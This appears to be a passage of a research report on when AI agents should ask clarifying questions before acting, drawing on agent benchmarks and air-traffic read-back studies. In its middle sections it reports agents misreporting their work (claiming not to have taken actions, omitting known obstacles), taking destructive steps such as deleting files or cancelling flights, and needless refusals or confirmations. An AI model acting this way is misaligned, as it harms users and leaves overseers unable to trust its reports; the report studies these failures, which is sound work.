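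In one study, models were trained to answer questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a question about the size of a tax loss when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. When trained with both an information reward and a bonus, the larger model asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Without the bonus, those figures fell to 17 and 4 percent. The information reward applies only when the model asks something, so it provides little guidance for cases where the model stays silent. Without the information reward, the model still asked for clarification on 76 percent of ambiguous requests, but its answers after asking were less accurate. In one case, a model without this training asked for "more context" and learned nothing, while the trained model asked which period the user meant.

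Both methods depend on information that is available in training but not in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues' method requires the user's true goal. Li and colleagues' method requires the right answer and a label for whether each request is ambiguous, and it uses a cooperative simulated user who knows the true intent.

The training rewards also fix how bad a mistake is relative to a question. Under Li and colleagues' bonus alone, asking increases the expected reward when the chance that a request is ambiguous is above one in three. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, while for the 40-hour deletion it is 1,200 times as bad. A model trained on one ratio may ask too rarely before a deletion and too often before opening a file. An agent could avoid this by first estimating the probability of error and then weighing how much harm an error in that particular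 action would do, but this requires a good probability estimate.

### Robots that ask for help

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can use a model's confidence scores even when they aren't accurate probabilities. It produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are several bowls, choosing the wrong one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model proposes actions and scores each one, and KnowNo then uses conformal prediction to select which ones to keep. If one action is left, the robot does it, and if several are left, it asks for help.

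To decide which options to keep, the designers collect example instructions whose right action they know. Suppose they have 99 examples and will accept a 10 percent chance of leaving out the right option. They rank the scores that the model gave the right action in each example and take the tenth lowest as the cutoff. If that is 0.15, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.15. For a new instruction of the same kind, the right option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of example scores, so it has at most a 10 in 100 chance of falling below the cutoff.

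In the backup example, if the two files scored 0.75 and 0.25, both would meet the cutoff and the agent would ask. If they scored 0.9 and 0.1, only the first would meet it, and the agent would delete that file. An overconfident model would often have given the right action a low score in the examples, which lowers the cutoff and leads to more questions. The method therefore corrects for overconfidence without knowing the true probabilities.

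A 10 percent risk is far too high for the 40-hour deletion, though. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 1,200, the designers would need at least 1,199 examples. With exactly that many, the cutoff would be the lowest score any right action received, so one strange example could make the agent ask almost every time. The guarantee is also an average over all instructions similar to the examples. An agent could meet it by being very reliable when opening files, even if it were much less reliable when deleting them.

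Later work has tried to reduce these drawbacks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options in the set, and reports that robots then asked for help less often than with earlier methods. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing such methods, mentions a 2024 improvement to KnowNo that also accounts for the risk of uncertain actions. *AmbiK* also tests a version that doesn't need the model's internal scores, which many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal. Terashima and colleagues point out that KnowNo assumes the person always answers correctly, so its guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the answer.

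### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The cost rule needs a *calibrated* probability: an agent that reports 90 percent confidence should be right about 90 percent of the time. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with five models on simulated shopping, household and web tasks. The agents stated their confidence at each step, and for all five models, confidence at the last step was systematically higher than the success rate. GPT-5.1's average gap was between 24 and 66 percentage points, depending on the task and the prompt.

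This was confidence about completing a task, which can fail for many reasons besides choosing the wrong object. But Khebour and Krishnaswamy found something similar for referents. One version of their untrained model was supposed to ask only when its confidence in a single candidate was below 60 percent. It didn't ask in 40 percent of ambiguous cases, although a guess among equally likely candidates can't be right more than half the time.

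Matsnev concludes that an agent's stated confidence can help rank its attempts by reliability, but that it needs correcting before it can serve as a probability. He also had agents report separately how confident they were in their next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed. This distinction is useful because an agent can find a task hard even when the request is clear. Agents that reported both were generally better at asking for clarification in the right cases.

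Even then, the same threshold affected models differently. In the household tasks, raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48 to 4 percent. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp still asked about nearly all of them, and asked fewer unnecessary questions. A developer who sets the threshold using one model can't assume it will work for another.

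An agent's confidence is also hard to check at the level needed for a deletion that would do serious harm if wrong. To be 95 percent sure that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,200, a developer would need to see it choose correctly about 3,600 times in a row in similar cases. Few will have that many recorded deletions with known right answers.

For such actions, however, overconfidence does much more harm than excessive caution. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of error at 1 in 2,000 and deletes a file without asking, but the real chance is 1 in 20. It avoids a two-minute question but loses an average of 120 minutes. An agent that makes the opposite mistake wastes two minutes. A developer who doesn't trust the estimates should therefore have the agent ask before any permanent deletion where the choice of file is a guess, and rely on the estimates only for actions where an error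 would do less harm.

### The file that isn't on the list

An agent searches one folder and finds only customers-old-backup, but the user meant the 2025 file in another folder. The agent calculates that p = 1 for the file it found, so the expected loss from acting is zero. The entropy is also zero, so no question seems to offer any information. Conformal prediction has only one option to keep, and BACE's rule is to answer when one candidate is left. The agent deletes the wrong file under any of these methods, and better calibration among the known candidates doesn't help because the right file isn't one of them.

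The agent can allow for this by reserving some probability for "something else". If searches like this one miss the intended file 1 time in 100, the chance of error is at least 1 percent even when the agent has found only one file. That is 12 times the threshold for the 40-hour deletion, so the agent should search more widely or ask. The hard part is estimating the miss rate, which requires records of past searches where someone later identified the right file.

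The experiments here help little with that estimate. Khebour and Krishnaswamy supplied every candidate, and Terashima and colleagues excluded from the test any object their model failed to detect, so those objects could never be the right answer. Conformal prediction can count a missing option as a failure if the calibration examples include such cases, but no cutoff can add an option the model didn't propose.

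The wording of a question can partly make up for leaving out the option the user wants. If the agent asks "Do you mean the copy from last week or the one from last month?", a user who wants last year's file may pick the closer date or assume that the agent has already ruled theirs out. If the agent adds "or a different one?" and says which folders it searched, the user has a reason to mention the missing file.

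## How often current agents ask before acting

Agents often don't ask for clarification when they should. Researchers usually measure this by giving an agent a mix of clear and unclear tasks, along with a simulated user who can answer questions. A good agent asks about the unclear tasks and does the clear ones without asking. Most of these tests make a task unclear by removing details, so they are better at showing whether an agent notices missing information than whether it notices that "the old customer backup" could refer to two files.

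### When details are missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 reports of problems in Python software that human reviewers had judged detailed enough to work from. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each, keeping the technical terms but dropping details such as code snippets and error messages. An agent received either the full or the short version, and could question a simulated user who had the full one. In the table, the agent was told in its prompt either that it could ask if anything was unclear, or that asking was critical to success.

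| Model | "Can ask": missed a short report | "Can ask": questioned a full report | "Critical": missed a short report | "Critical": questioned a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

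The stronger prompt usually reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer short reports but began questioning more than a third of the full ones, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek-V2, oddly, asked less than before. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

These reports contained less technical detail than vague reports from real users usually do, so their gaps should have been easier to spot. Asking questions was also useful. When the experimenters required agents to ask, Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems from the short reports as from the full ones. The newest models tested, Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, date from 2025.

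An agent could find those gaps by reading the report carefully, but it can discover a second backup only by listing the storage. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI tested this kind of discovery. They built 300 tasks, half software problems and half database queries, and planted three to five gaps in each. An agent can find many of these gaps only while doing the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 60 percent of the gaps in the database queries, but only 11 percent when it couldn't look at the database.

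Missing details make up 42 percent of the gaps, ambiguous requests 36 percent and contradictions 22 percent. Some gaps closely resemble the case of the two backups. For example, one query mentions a school's "overall" rating, but the database has seven rating columns with similar labels. However, the main results combine all three kinds. In this table, a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three tries.

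| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, queries | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
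| GPT-5.4 Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

The drop in solved tasks is so steep partly because an agent failed a task if it missed a single gap. If a task has four gaps and an agent has an independent 62 percent chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in 15 percent of tries. Given three tries, it will do so at least once 38 percent of the time, which happens to match Opus 4.6's score on queries. Elfeki and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking. In everyday work, where many gaps have a sensible default, the same habits would do less damage.

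Newer models still ask in only a minority of cases. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user reworded 74 web tasks as different people might put them, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, and sometimes left out requirements. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent, while the other seven models asked in 5 percent or fewer.

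Asking more questions would probably not have fixed most of the failures in that test. In 60 percent of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the loss.

Agents that do ask may ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in 300 sessions of simulated office work, 72 percent of the agents' first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the session. By then, an agent clearing out storage could have deleted the wrong backup.

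### When several things fit the description

Liu and colleagues directly compared missing details with ambiguity. AgentAbstain, their test of whether agents hold back when they should, has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair gives the agent what it needs to act, and the other is the same except for a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

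Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 percent of pairs, with Claude Opus 4.7 slightly behind. The models averaged 51 percent when the change was a missing value and 39 percent when it was an ambiguous action, and 16 of the 17 did worse on ambiguous actions. This fits the Noisy ToolBench team's view that multiple referents are harder to detect than missing information. However, the comparison doesn't isolate referents, because an ambiguous action can also leave open what to do. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so individual models' scores are rough.

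The stakes made little difference. Agents correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8 percent of those that only called for a report. Under the cost rule, an agent should be much quicker to ask before a deletion than before a report. Ji and colleagues also found little difference when they moved a vague instruction to a production system.

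DiscoBench is the most direct test of confusable referents. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. They then replaced identifying details with ones that several candidates share. For example, a question about a particular novel might become one about a novel by an author who wrote five. This produced 463 ambiguous points. Of these, 38 percent involve several entities that fit one description, and 24 percent involve different versions or dates of the same thing, as with the backups. The rest involve unstated criteria or false statements.

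Each question has 2.2 ambiguous points on average. Without any hint about ambiguity, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked the user most often, at 0.84 times per question. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 times and Qwen3.6-Max 0.07 times. A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised these figures to 1.40, 1.05 and 0.42. All these figures somewhat understate the agents' willingness to ask, since an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later ambiguous points.

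Tao and colleagues found that false statements were often easier for models to detect, probably because the search results contradict them. But when several entities fit a description, each search result looks fine by itself.

Tao and colleagues then compared what happened at 146 ambiguous points, depending on how the agent behaved:

| What the agent did | How often it got past the point |
|---|---|
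| Searched, then asked the user | 93% |
| Guessed with little searching | 57% |
| Kept searching, then guessed | 52% |

The agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked when the ambiguity was easier to resolve. The simulated user also always had a clue that settled it. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points, and searching more before guessing didn't help the agents. The newest models tested here and in AgentAbstain, such as Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

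### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

Some agents don't notice ambiguity, while others notice it but proceed without asking. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate the two cases using 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some questions had ambiguous referents, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", a name shared by several fictional characters. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models tested recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when the same models were simply given the questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time.

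The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than those figures suggest, because several of them also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model like that would pester people constantly if it asked every time it suspected ambiguity. The models are also old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the strongest), and they were answering questions, so a wrong guess couldn't damage any files.

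Elfeki and colleagues sorted the failures in HiL-Bench by type. In 45 percent of the failures they attributed to alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex usually went wrong earlier, rarely noticing that anything was missing. On queries, most of their tool failures came from calling the right tool with the wrong inputs.

In some AgentAbstain tasks, the reason to stop appears only once the agent has started work. In 74 percent of the cases where agents failed to stop in these tasks, they had already seen that reason in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, 2.6 percent of those where the agent should have held back, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't.

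An agent can also leave a problem out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests in which a problem such as a missing file blocked their work. The accompanying safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. These tests don't measure how often the models ask. But if an agent can't find customers-backup-2025 and doesn't mention it, the user loses the best clue that the agent may have deleted something else.

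### Questions nobody needed

Agents also ask questions they shouldn't. Pu and colleagues call a question redundant if the agent has already asked it, and unnecessary if the instruction already contains the answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary if the model asks it after every gap has been filled. Agents can ask the user for information they could look up themselves.

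Most of the questions that agents asked in PersonaCUABench were unnecessary. Of the 609 questions, 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent concerned something the user had already said, and 23 percent had nothing to do with any requirement. If each question takes two minutes to answer, the user spends about eight minutes answering questions for each missing requirement the agent asks about.

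Some of the 53 percent may have been useful. An agent that asks about something the user has already said may be checking that it understood, and this can expose a misunderstanding even when the user has left nothing out.

An agent can ask too few questions and still ask mostly irrelevant ones. On the query tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 15 percent of the planted gaps, and three quarters of its questions matched no gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked well-targeted questions on query tasks, but 72 percent of its questions on software tasks matched no gap. The scoring is strict, since a question that a colleague would find reasonable counts as irrelevant unless it matches a planted gap.

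In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 learned from the user which files to change in about 30 percent of the problems, although they could have found this in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12 percent. It usually explored the code first and then asked only about what it couldn't find, so it needed four questions per problem to learn about as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. When Qwen was told the file locations, it tended to search for them anyway. DeepSeek also asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem often wouldn't know.

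Asking often does not guarantee success either. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of its 100 sessions and succeeded in 3. Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11, although GPT-5.2's questions were more specific. For example, GPT-5.2 asked whether "Q1" meant the financial or the calendar year. Both success rates are so low that the difference may have little to do with questions.

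*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, finds that they often fail to recognise when they need to ask the user a question. The questions they do ask get near-perfect marks for form, although the agents sometimes ask which colour or seating section the user wants without listing the options shown on the screen.

An overly cautious agent may also refuse a task or ask for permission it doesn't need. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should hold back (79 percent) than when it should act (76.5 percent). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, acting correctly in 92 percent of the tasks that called for action but holding back in only 44 percent of those that didn't. Opus's 23.5 percent failure rate on tasks that called for action is an upper limit on its needless caution, because some failures are ordinary mistakes. OpenAI found "Requesting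 Unnecessary Confirmations" in GPT-5.1 Thinking and tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same behavior.

### Why agents guess

Training is the usual explanation. Su and Cardie argue that developers train models to produce answers that people rate as helpful, and that a model learns not to express doubt if confident answers earn higher ratings. They didn't test this, but changes between model generations suggest that training choices matter. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more often when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. When Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, even in the type of work it hadn't trained on.

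*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Shaikh and colleagues, makes the related point that developers train models to act directly on commands. Shaikh and colleagues compared model replies with what people said in real conversations, looking for *grounding acts*, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), models were 77.5 percent less likely than people to produce these acts and often presumed common ground instead. For example, a model might act as if it and the user had already agreed which file "the old customer backup" was. The comparison used early chat models, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current agents.

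Benchmark scoring may also encourage guessing. Elfeki and colleagues point out that most benchmarks reward only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that stops to ask always fails, while one that picks one of two backups at random is right half the time.

Scoring can penalise an agent for obeying the user. In one PersonaCUABench task, an older user wanted to hire someone but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The simulated user gave it five out of five, but the original benchmark's automatic check marked the task as failed. Stops requested by the user account for 11 percent of the runs that lost points. Outsiders can't easily tell how much scores like these influence what developers train for.

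Finding relevant information can also make a model less likely to ask. When Su and Cardie supplied passages from Wikipedia, the models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55 percent, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages also helped them recognise clear questions, but not ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie think models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. An agent that finds a file called customers-old-backup could make the same mistake. Searching before asking is still useful, since the agents in DiscoBench did best when they did both in that order.

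A model may keep building on an assumption it has made. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, includes a conversation in which the user reveals a calorie problem piece by piece. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, first described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It kept updating those details as the user supplied the real ones, and finally gave the calories for only one of the two items it should have added up. Similarly, an agent that decides early that the user means customers-old-backup may take later remarks about "the backup" to be about that file, including remarks that should have made it reconsider.

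Developers can also discourage questions without meaning to. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* attributes those deletions to a mishandled directory setting, which asking what the user meant would not have caught. But it adds that OpenAI's documentation describes a broader tendency to find another way forward and take destructive steps when the model should ask the user. The tendency is stronger when developers instruct the model to be especially persistent.

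## How read-back catches errors, and how well it works on air traffic radio

A read-back, unlike a clarifying question, can catch a mistake that the receiver doesn't suspect. Pilots have read instructions back to air traffic controllers for decades, and researchers have counted the mistakes in more than 200 hours of recordings.

### The procedure on the radio

The crews in one area share a radio frequency and hear everything the controller says. The controller therefore starts with a *call sign*, the name that identifies one flight, and then gives the instruction, for example to descend to 10,000 feet. The pilot reads back the instruction and adds the call sign. If the pilot says 11,000 instead, the controller corrects the number and the pilot reads it back again. If the read-back is right, the controller often says nothing.

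The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for this in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2016). Two guides, *Read-back or Hear-back* and the *Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions*, list what pilots must always read back:

- route clearances
- instructions to enter, land on, take off from, stop short of, cross or taxi back along a runway
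- the runway in use, and any instruction about altitude, heading or speed
- altimeter settings (the air pressure to which pilots set their altimeters), the codes that identify aircraft on radar, and transition levels (the height at which descending crews switch from a standard pressure setting to the local one)

Pilots can acknowledge other instructions without reading them back, as long as the acknowledgement clearly shows that they have understood and will comply. A read-back must include the call sign. The controller must listen to the read-back and should challenge it if the call sign is missing. When ICAO audits a country, it asks whether the authorities there enforce the read-back requirements.

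The United States is more lenient. Under the paragraph *2-4-3. Pilot Acknowledgment/Read Back* in its order to controllers, they must make sure that read-backs are correct and that pilots read back any instruction to stop short of a runway. But pilots may often answer with "Roger" or "Wilco" (will comply) and their call sign. A controller who hears "Roger" can't tell whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly. All the recordings discussed below come from the United States.

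### 10,000 feet heard as 11,000

*Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988), a study for NASA, begins with a controller asking a crew, "ABC, where are you going?" The controller had assigned the flight 10,000 feet, spoken as "one zero thousand" on the radio. The crew had heard "one one thousand" and read back 11,000, and the controller hadn't corrected them. The controller then told them to turn right and descend immediately because another aircraft was ahead of them at 11,000 feet.

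The read-back revealed the mistake, since the crew told the controller the wrong number before acting on it. If they had answered "Roger", the controller could not have caught the mistake from their reply. The hear-back failed because the controller did not correct the number, and the crew took the silence as agreement.

Monan, a former airline operations director, analysed 417 incidents that pilots and controllers had reported between April 1981 and July 1983. Crews misheard numbers in 174 of them, including 28 mix-ups between 10,000 and 11,000 feet. In 148 incidents, an aircraft came unacceptably close to another. Pilots repeatedly wrote that they had read back the instruction, heard no objection and gone ahead. One pilot thought most controllers wouldn't notice if he read back his social security number instead. At the time, no written rule required American controllers to listen to read-backs.

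Silence can also mean that a message was lost. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues studied ten hours of radio traffic from 2016 for *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (2017) and found that almost 2 percent of transmissions collided with another one or didn't get through. An agent that announces a deletion and proceeds after a minute unless the user objects is also relying on silence, which may mean that the user agrees or that the user is away and hasn't seen the message.

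A read-back can't catch a mistake that happens after it. In another 71 of Monan's cases, crews heard and read back the right numbers but then flew the wrong ones, usually because they had misused their altitude-warning device.

### How often pilots and controllers get it wrong

Recordings show how often read-back fails better than incident reports do, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 48 hours of recordings from eight approach facilities, which handle aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. Of the controllers' 13,089 transmissions, 9,409 carried instructions or other substantive content, and fewer than 1 percent of these led to a communication error. About 1 percent of the pilots' read-backs were wrong, and controllers left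 40 percent of those uncorrected.

An earlier study of control towers, *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994), had similar results. It found 19 wrong read-backs in response to 8,444 messages, and controllers missed seven of them. But pilots gave a full read-back to only 28 percent of the messages, so they could have misunderstood others without anyone noticing.

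Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, quote much worse figures from a later study, in which 6 percent of read-backs were wrong and 92 percent of the errors went uncorrected. They cite a 2009 report on high-altitude traffic, but the figures match a 2006 report on approach facilities, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. For that report, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix analysed about 50 hours of radio traffic from five of the busiest facilities. They checked 11,159 messages against the pilots' replies and found 688 faulty read-backs containing 723 errors. Controllers corrected 58 of those errors.

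Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as an error. Prinzo and colleagues compared read-backs with the official wording. If a controller said "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answered "two one zero", they counted an error because the pilot left out "heading". When they scored more loosely, allowing partial numbers and some missing words, only 1.3 percent of read-backs were wrong, which is close to the 1996 figure. The 1996 report doesn't include its criteria.

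The strict scoring also explains part of the difference in corrections, because controllers rarely objected to omissions:

| Error in the read-back | Number | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 461 | 8 (2%) |
| Something replaced | 243 | 46 (19%) |
| Items in the wrong order | 19 | 4 (21%) |

This doesn't explain all of it. Of the 243 replacements, 128 were wrong numbers, which any scoring method should count as errors. Controllers corrected 38 of these, or 30 percent, compared with 60 percent of all errors in the 1996 study. They corrected only 4 of the 13 wrong altitudes.

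Workload may be one reason. The facilities gave Prinzo and colleagues recordings of their busiest periods, whereas half of the 1996 recordings came from periods of moderate traffic. Controllers, who can see on radar what an aircraft does next, may also notice an error and let it pass. Prinzo and colleagues write that researchers sitting beside controllers often hear them whisper "close enough". Researchers can't tell from the sound recordings whether a controller missed an error or ignored it.

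Some omissions do matter, however. In one of Monan's examples, a pilot took "heading three three zero" as permission to climb to flight level 330, or about 33,000 feet. The controller couldn't have detected that mistake from a read-back of only "three three zero", but could have from "climbing to three three zero".

The measured error rate depends heavily on whether omissions count as errors. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (2009), which Chen and colleagues cited, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix used 51 hours of recordings from centres that control aircraft between airports. They rated 71 percent of pilots' responses as faulty when they counted omissions, but only 4 percent contained a replaced or reordered item. Across these studies, about 1 to 4 percent of read-backs seem to contain wrong information, and controllers leave between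 40 and 80 percent of those errors uncorrected.

### Long messages, similar names and expectations

Pilots make more mistakes when a controller gives several instructions at once. In the 2006 study, 3.8 percent of read-backs were faulty when a message covered one topic, such as a heading or an altitude. The figure rose to 6.1 percent with two topics, 8.5 percent with three and 25.7 percent with four.

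Some increase is inevitable, because a longer message gives pilots more chances to make an error. If every topic carried an independent 3.8 percent risk, four topics would lead to errors in 14.5 percent of read-backs. Pilots did slightly better than this predicts with two or three topics, but much worse with four. They may have been unable to remember that much, or may have deliberately shortened long read-backs, which the strict scoring penalised. Prinzo and colleagues later recommended a limit of three topics per message.

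Text on a screen strains memory less, but an agent's read-back can still be too long. If it lists ten facts about a file, the user may skim past the date.

Similar names are another common problem. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, studied 386 incident reports. The most common contributing factors were similar call signs on the same frequency, pilots' expectations and the controller's workload. In 47 percent of the errors, a pilot read an instruction back wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In 25 percent, there was no read-back. These percentages cover only errors that people chose to report, so they don't show how often each kind happens.

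Prinzo and colleagues found four cases in their 2006 recordings where the wrong crew accepted an instruction. In one case, the controller assigned an altitude to flight 283 and flight 253 answered. The controller noticed and corrected the mistake at once. In another, two flights of the same airline were expecting to change frequency. The wrong crew took the instruction and switched, so the controller could no longer reach them to correct the mistake.

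Controllers can detect such mistakes from the call sign, but they don't always check it. In the 1996 study, pilots replied 79 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53 percent of these mismatches went uncorrected.

Pilots and controllers can both hear what they expect to hear. One reporter told Monan that crews who have asked for a particular altitude tend to hear the next instruction as permission for it. In 18 percent of the errors in the 1998 study, the controller didn't react when the pilot correctly repeated the controller's own slip or stated an intention based on wrong information. A controller who means 10,000 but says 11,000 may still be thinking of 10,000 when the pilot answers "one one thousand".

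The same thing can happen with the two backups. A user who expects the agent to delete the 2025 file may see "customers-old-backup" and take it as a name for that file. The more similar two candidates' names are, the more easily the agent can confuse them and the user can miss the mistake.

How fast controllers speak also matters. The 1998 report cites a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. The instructions led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat 5 percent of the time at 156 words per minute and 12 percent of the time at 210.

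### Software that checks the read-back

Software could also listen for the many errors that controllers miss. Chen and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, tested this idea in 2017 with recordings from John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York. Speech recognition software transcribed the controller and the pilot, and another program extracted the instructions from both transcripts for comparison.

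The team simulated alerts for one instruction, to stop short of a runway. Controllers gave it 220 times. Pilots read it back completely 199 times and left out some or all of it 21 times. The system would have flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete read-backs, but also 18 of the complete ones, so about half of its alerts would have been false.

A larger share of alerts would be false if errors were rarer. Suppose 1 percent of read-backs are wrong and the software performs as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 read-backs, it would flag about 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 895 of the 9,900 right ones. Only about one alert in eleven would be real, and a controller might soon ignore the alerts.

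Better speech recognition would reduce the false alerts. The test used an older recogniser that got 32 percent of pilots' words wrong, and neural networks were already reducing its errors in early trials. But the software also has to identify which differences matter. Chen and colleagues examined 150 conversations. Pilots often reordered instructions or left out parts, but controllers demanded a correction in only three of the conversations. In one of these, the pilot read back "one three left" instead of "three one left", repeated the mistake after the first correction, and got it right after the second.

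Software that compares the controller's words with the pilot's read-back can't detect when the controller misspeaks, even if its speech recognition is perfect. If the controller says 11,000 by mistake and the pilot repeats it correctly, the two match. A program that compared an agent's read-back with the user's typed words would also miss any case where the user typed the wrong name.

### How many errors survive

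A simple formula describes what a read-back can achieve. Let *e* be the rate at which the receiver misunderstands instructions, *d* the chance that the read-back shows a misunderstanding, and *h* the chance that the sender notices it when it does. The sender then catches a share *dh* of the misunderstandings, so the rate of errors that survive is:

e(1 − dh)

Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 percent of instructions and the user notices 90 percent of the mistakes that a read-back shows. Out of 1,000 instructions, the agent misunderstands 50. If the read-back always shows the mistake (d = 1), the user catches 45 and misses five, which leaves an error rate of 0.5 percent. If the read-back never shows the mistake (d = 0), the user catches none, and the error rate stays at 5 percent however carefully the user reads.

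Because *d* and *h* are multiplied, improving the smaller one usually helps more. With *d* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.9, 4.1 percent of instructions still go wrong. A user who never missed anything would reduce this only to 4 percent, but an agent that raised *d* to 0.9 would reduce it to about 1 percent.

The radio studies suggest that 90 percent is optimistic for *h*. If users corrected 60 percent of the errors shown to them, as controllers did in the 1996 study, 2 percent of instructions would go wrong even with d = 1. If they corrected 30 percent, as controllers did with wrong numbers in the 2006 study, 3.5 percent would go wrong. Recordings can't provide a full estimate of *e* or *d*, because a pilot who misunderstands an instruction but reads it back correctly sounds the same as one who understood it.

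The formula also assumes that a correction always works, which isn't quite true, as the case of the pilot at Kennedy airport shows. And it treats *e* as fixed, although people may take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Monan was surprised by how completely pilots relied on controllers to catch theirs. The 1996 report by Cardosi and colleagues advises pilots to ask when they are unsure instead of waiting for a correction. An agent that guesses freely because the user will see a read-back has a higher *e*, which cancels out some of the benefit of the read-back.

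### A read-back for the backup

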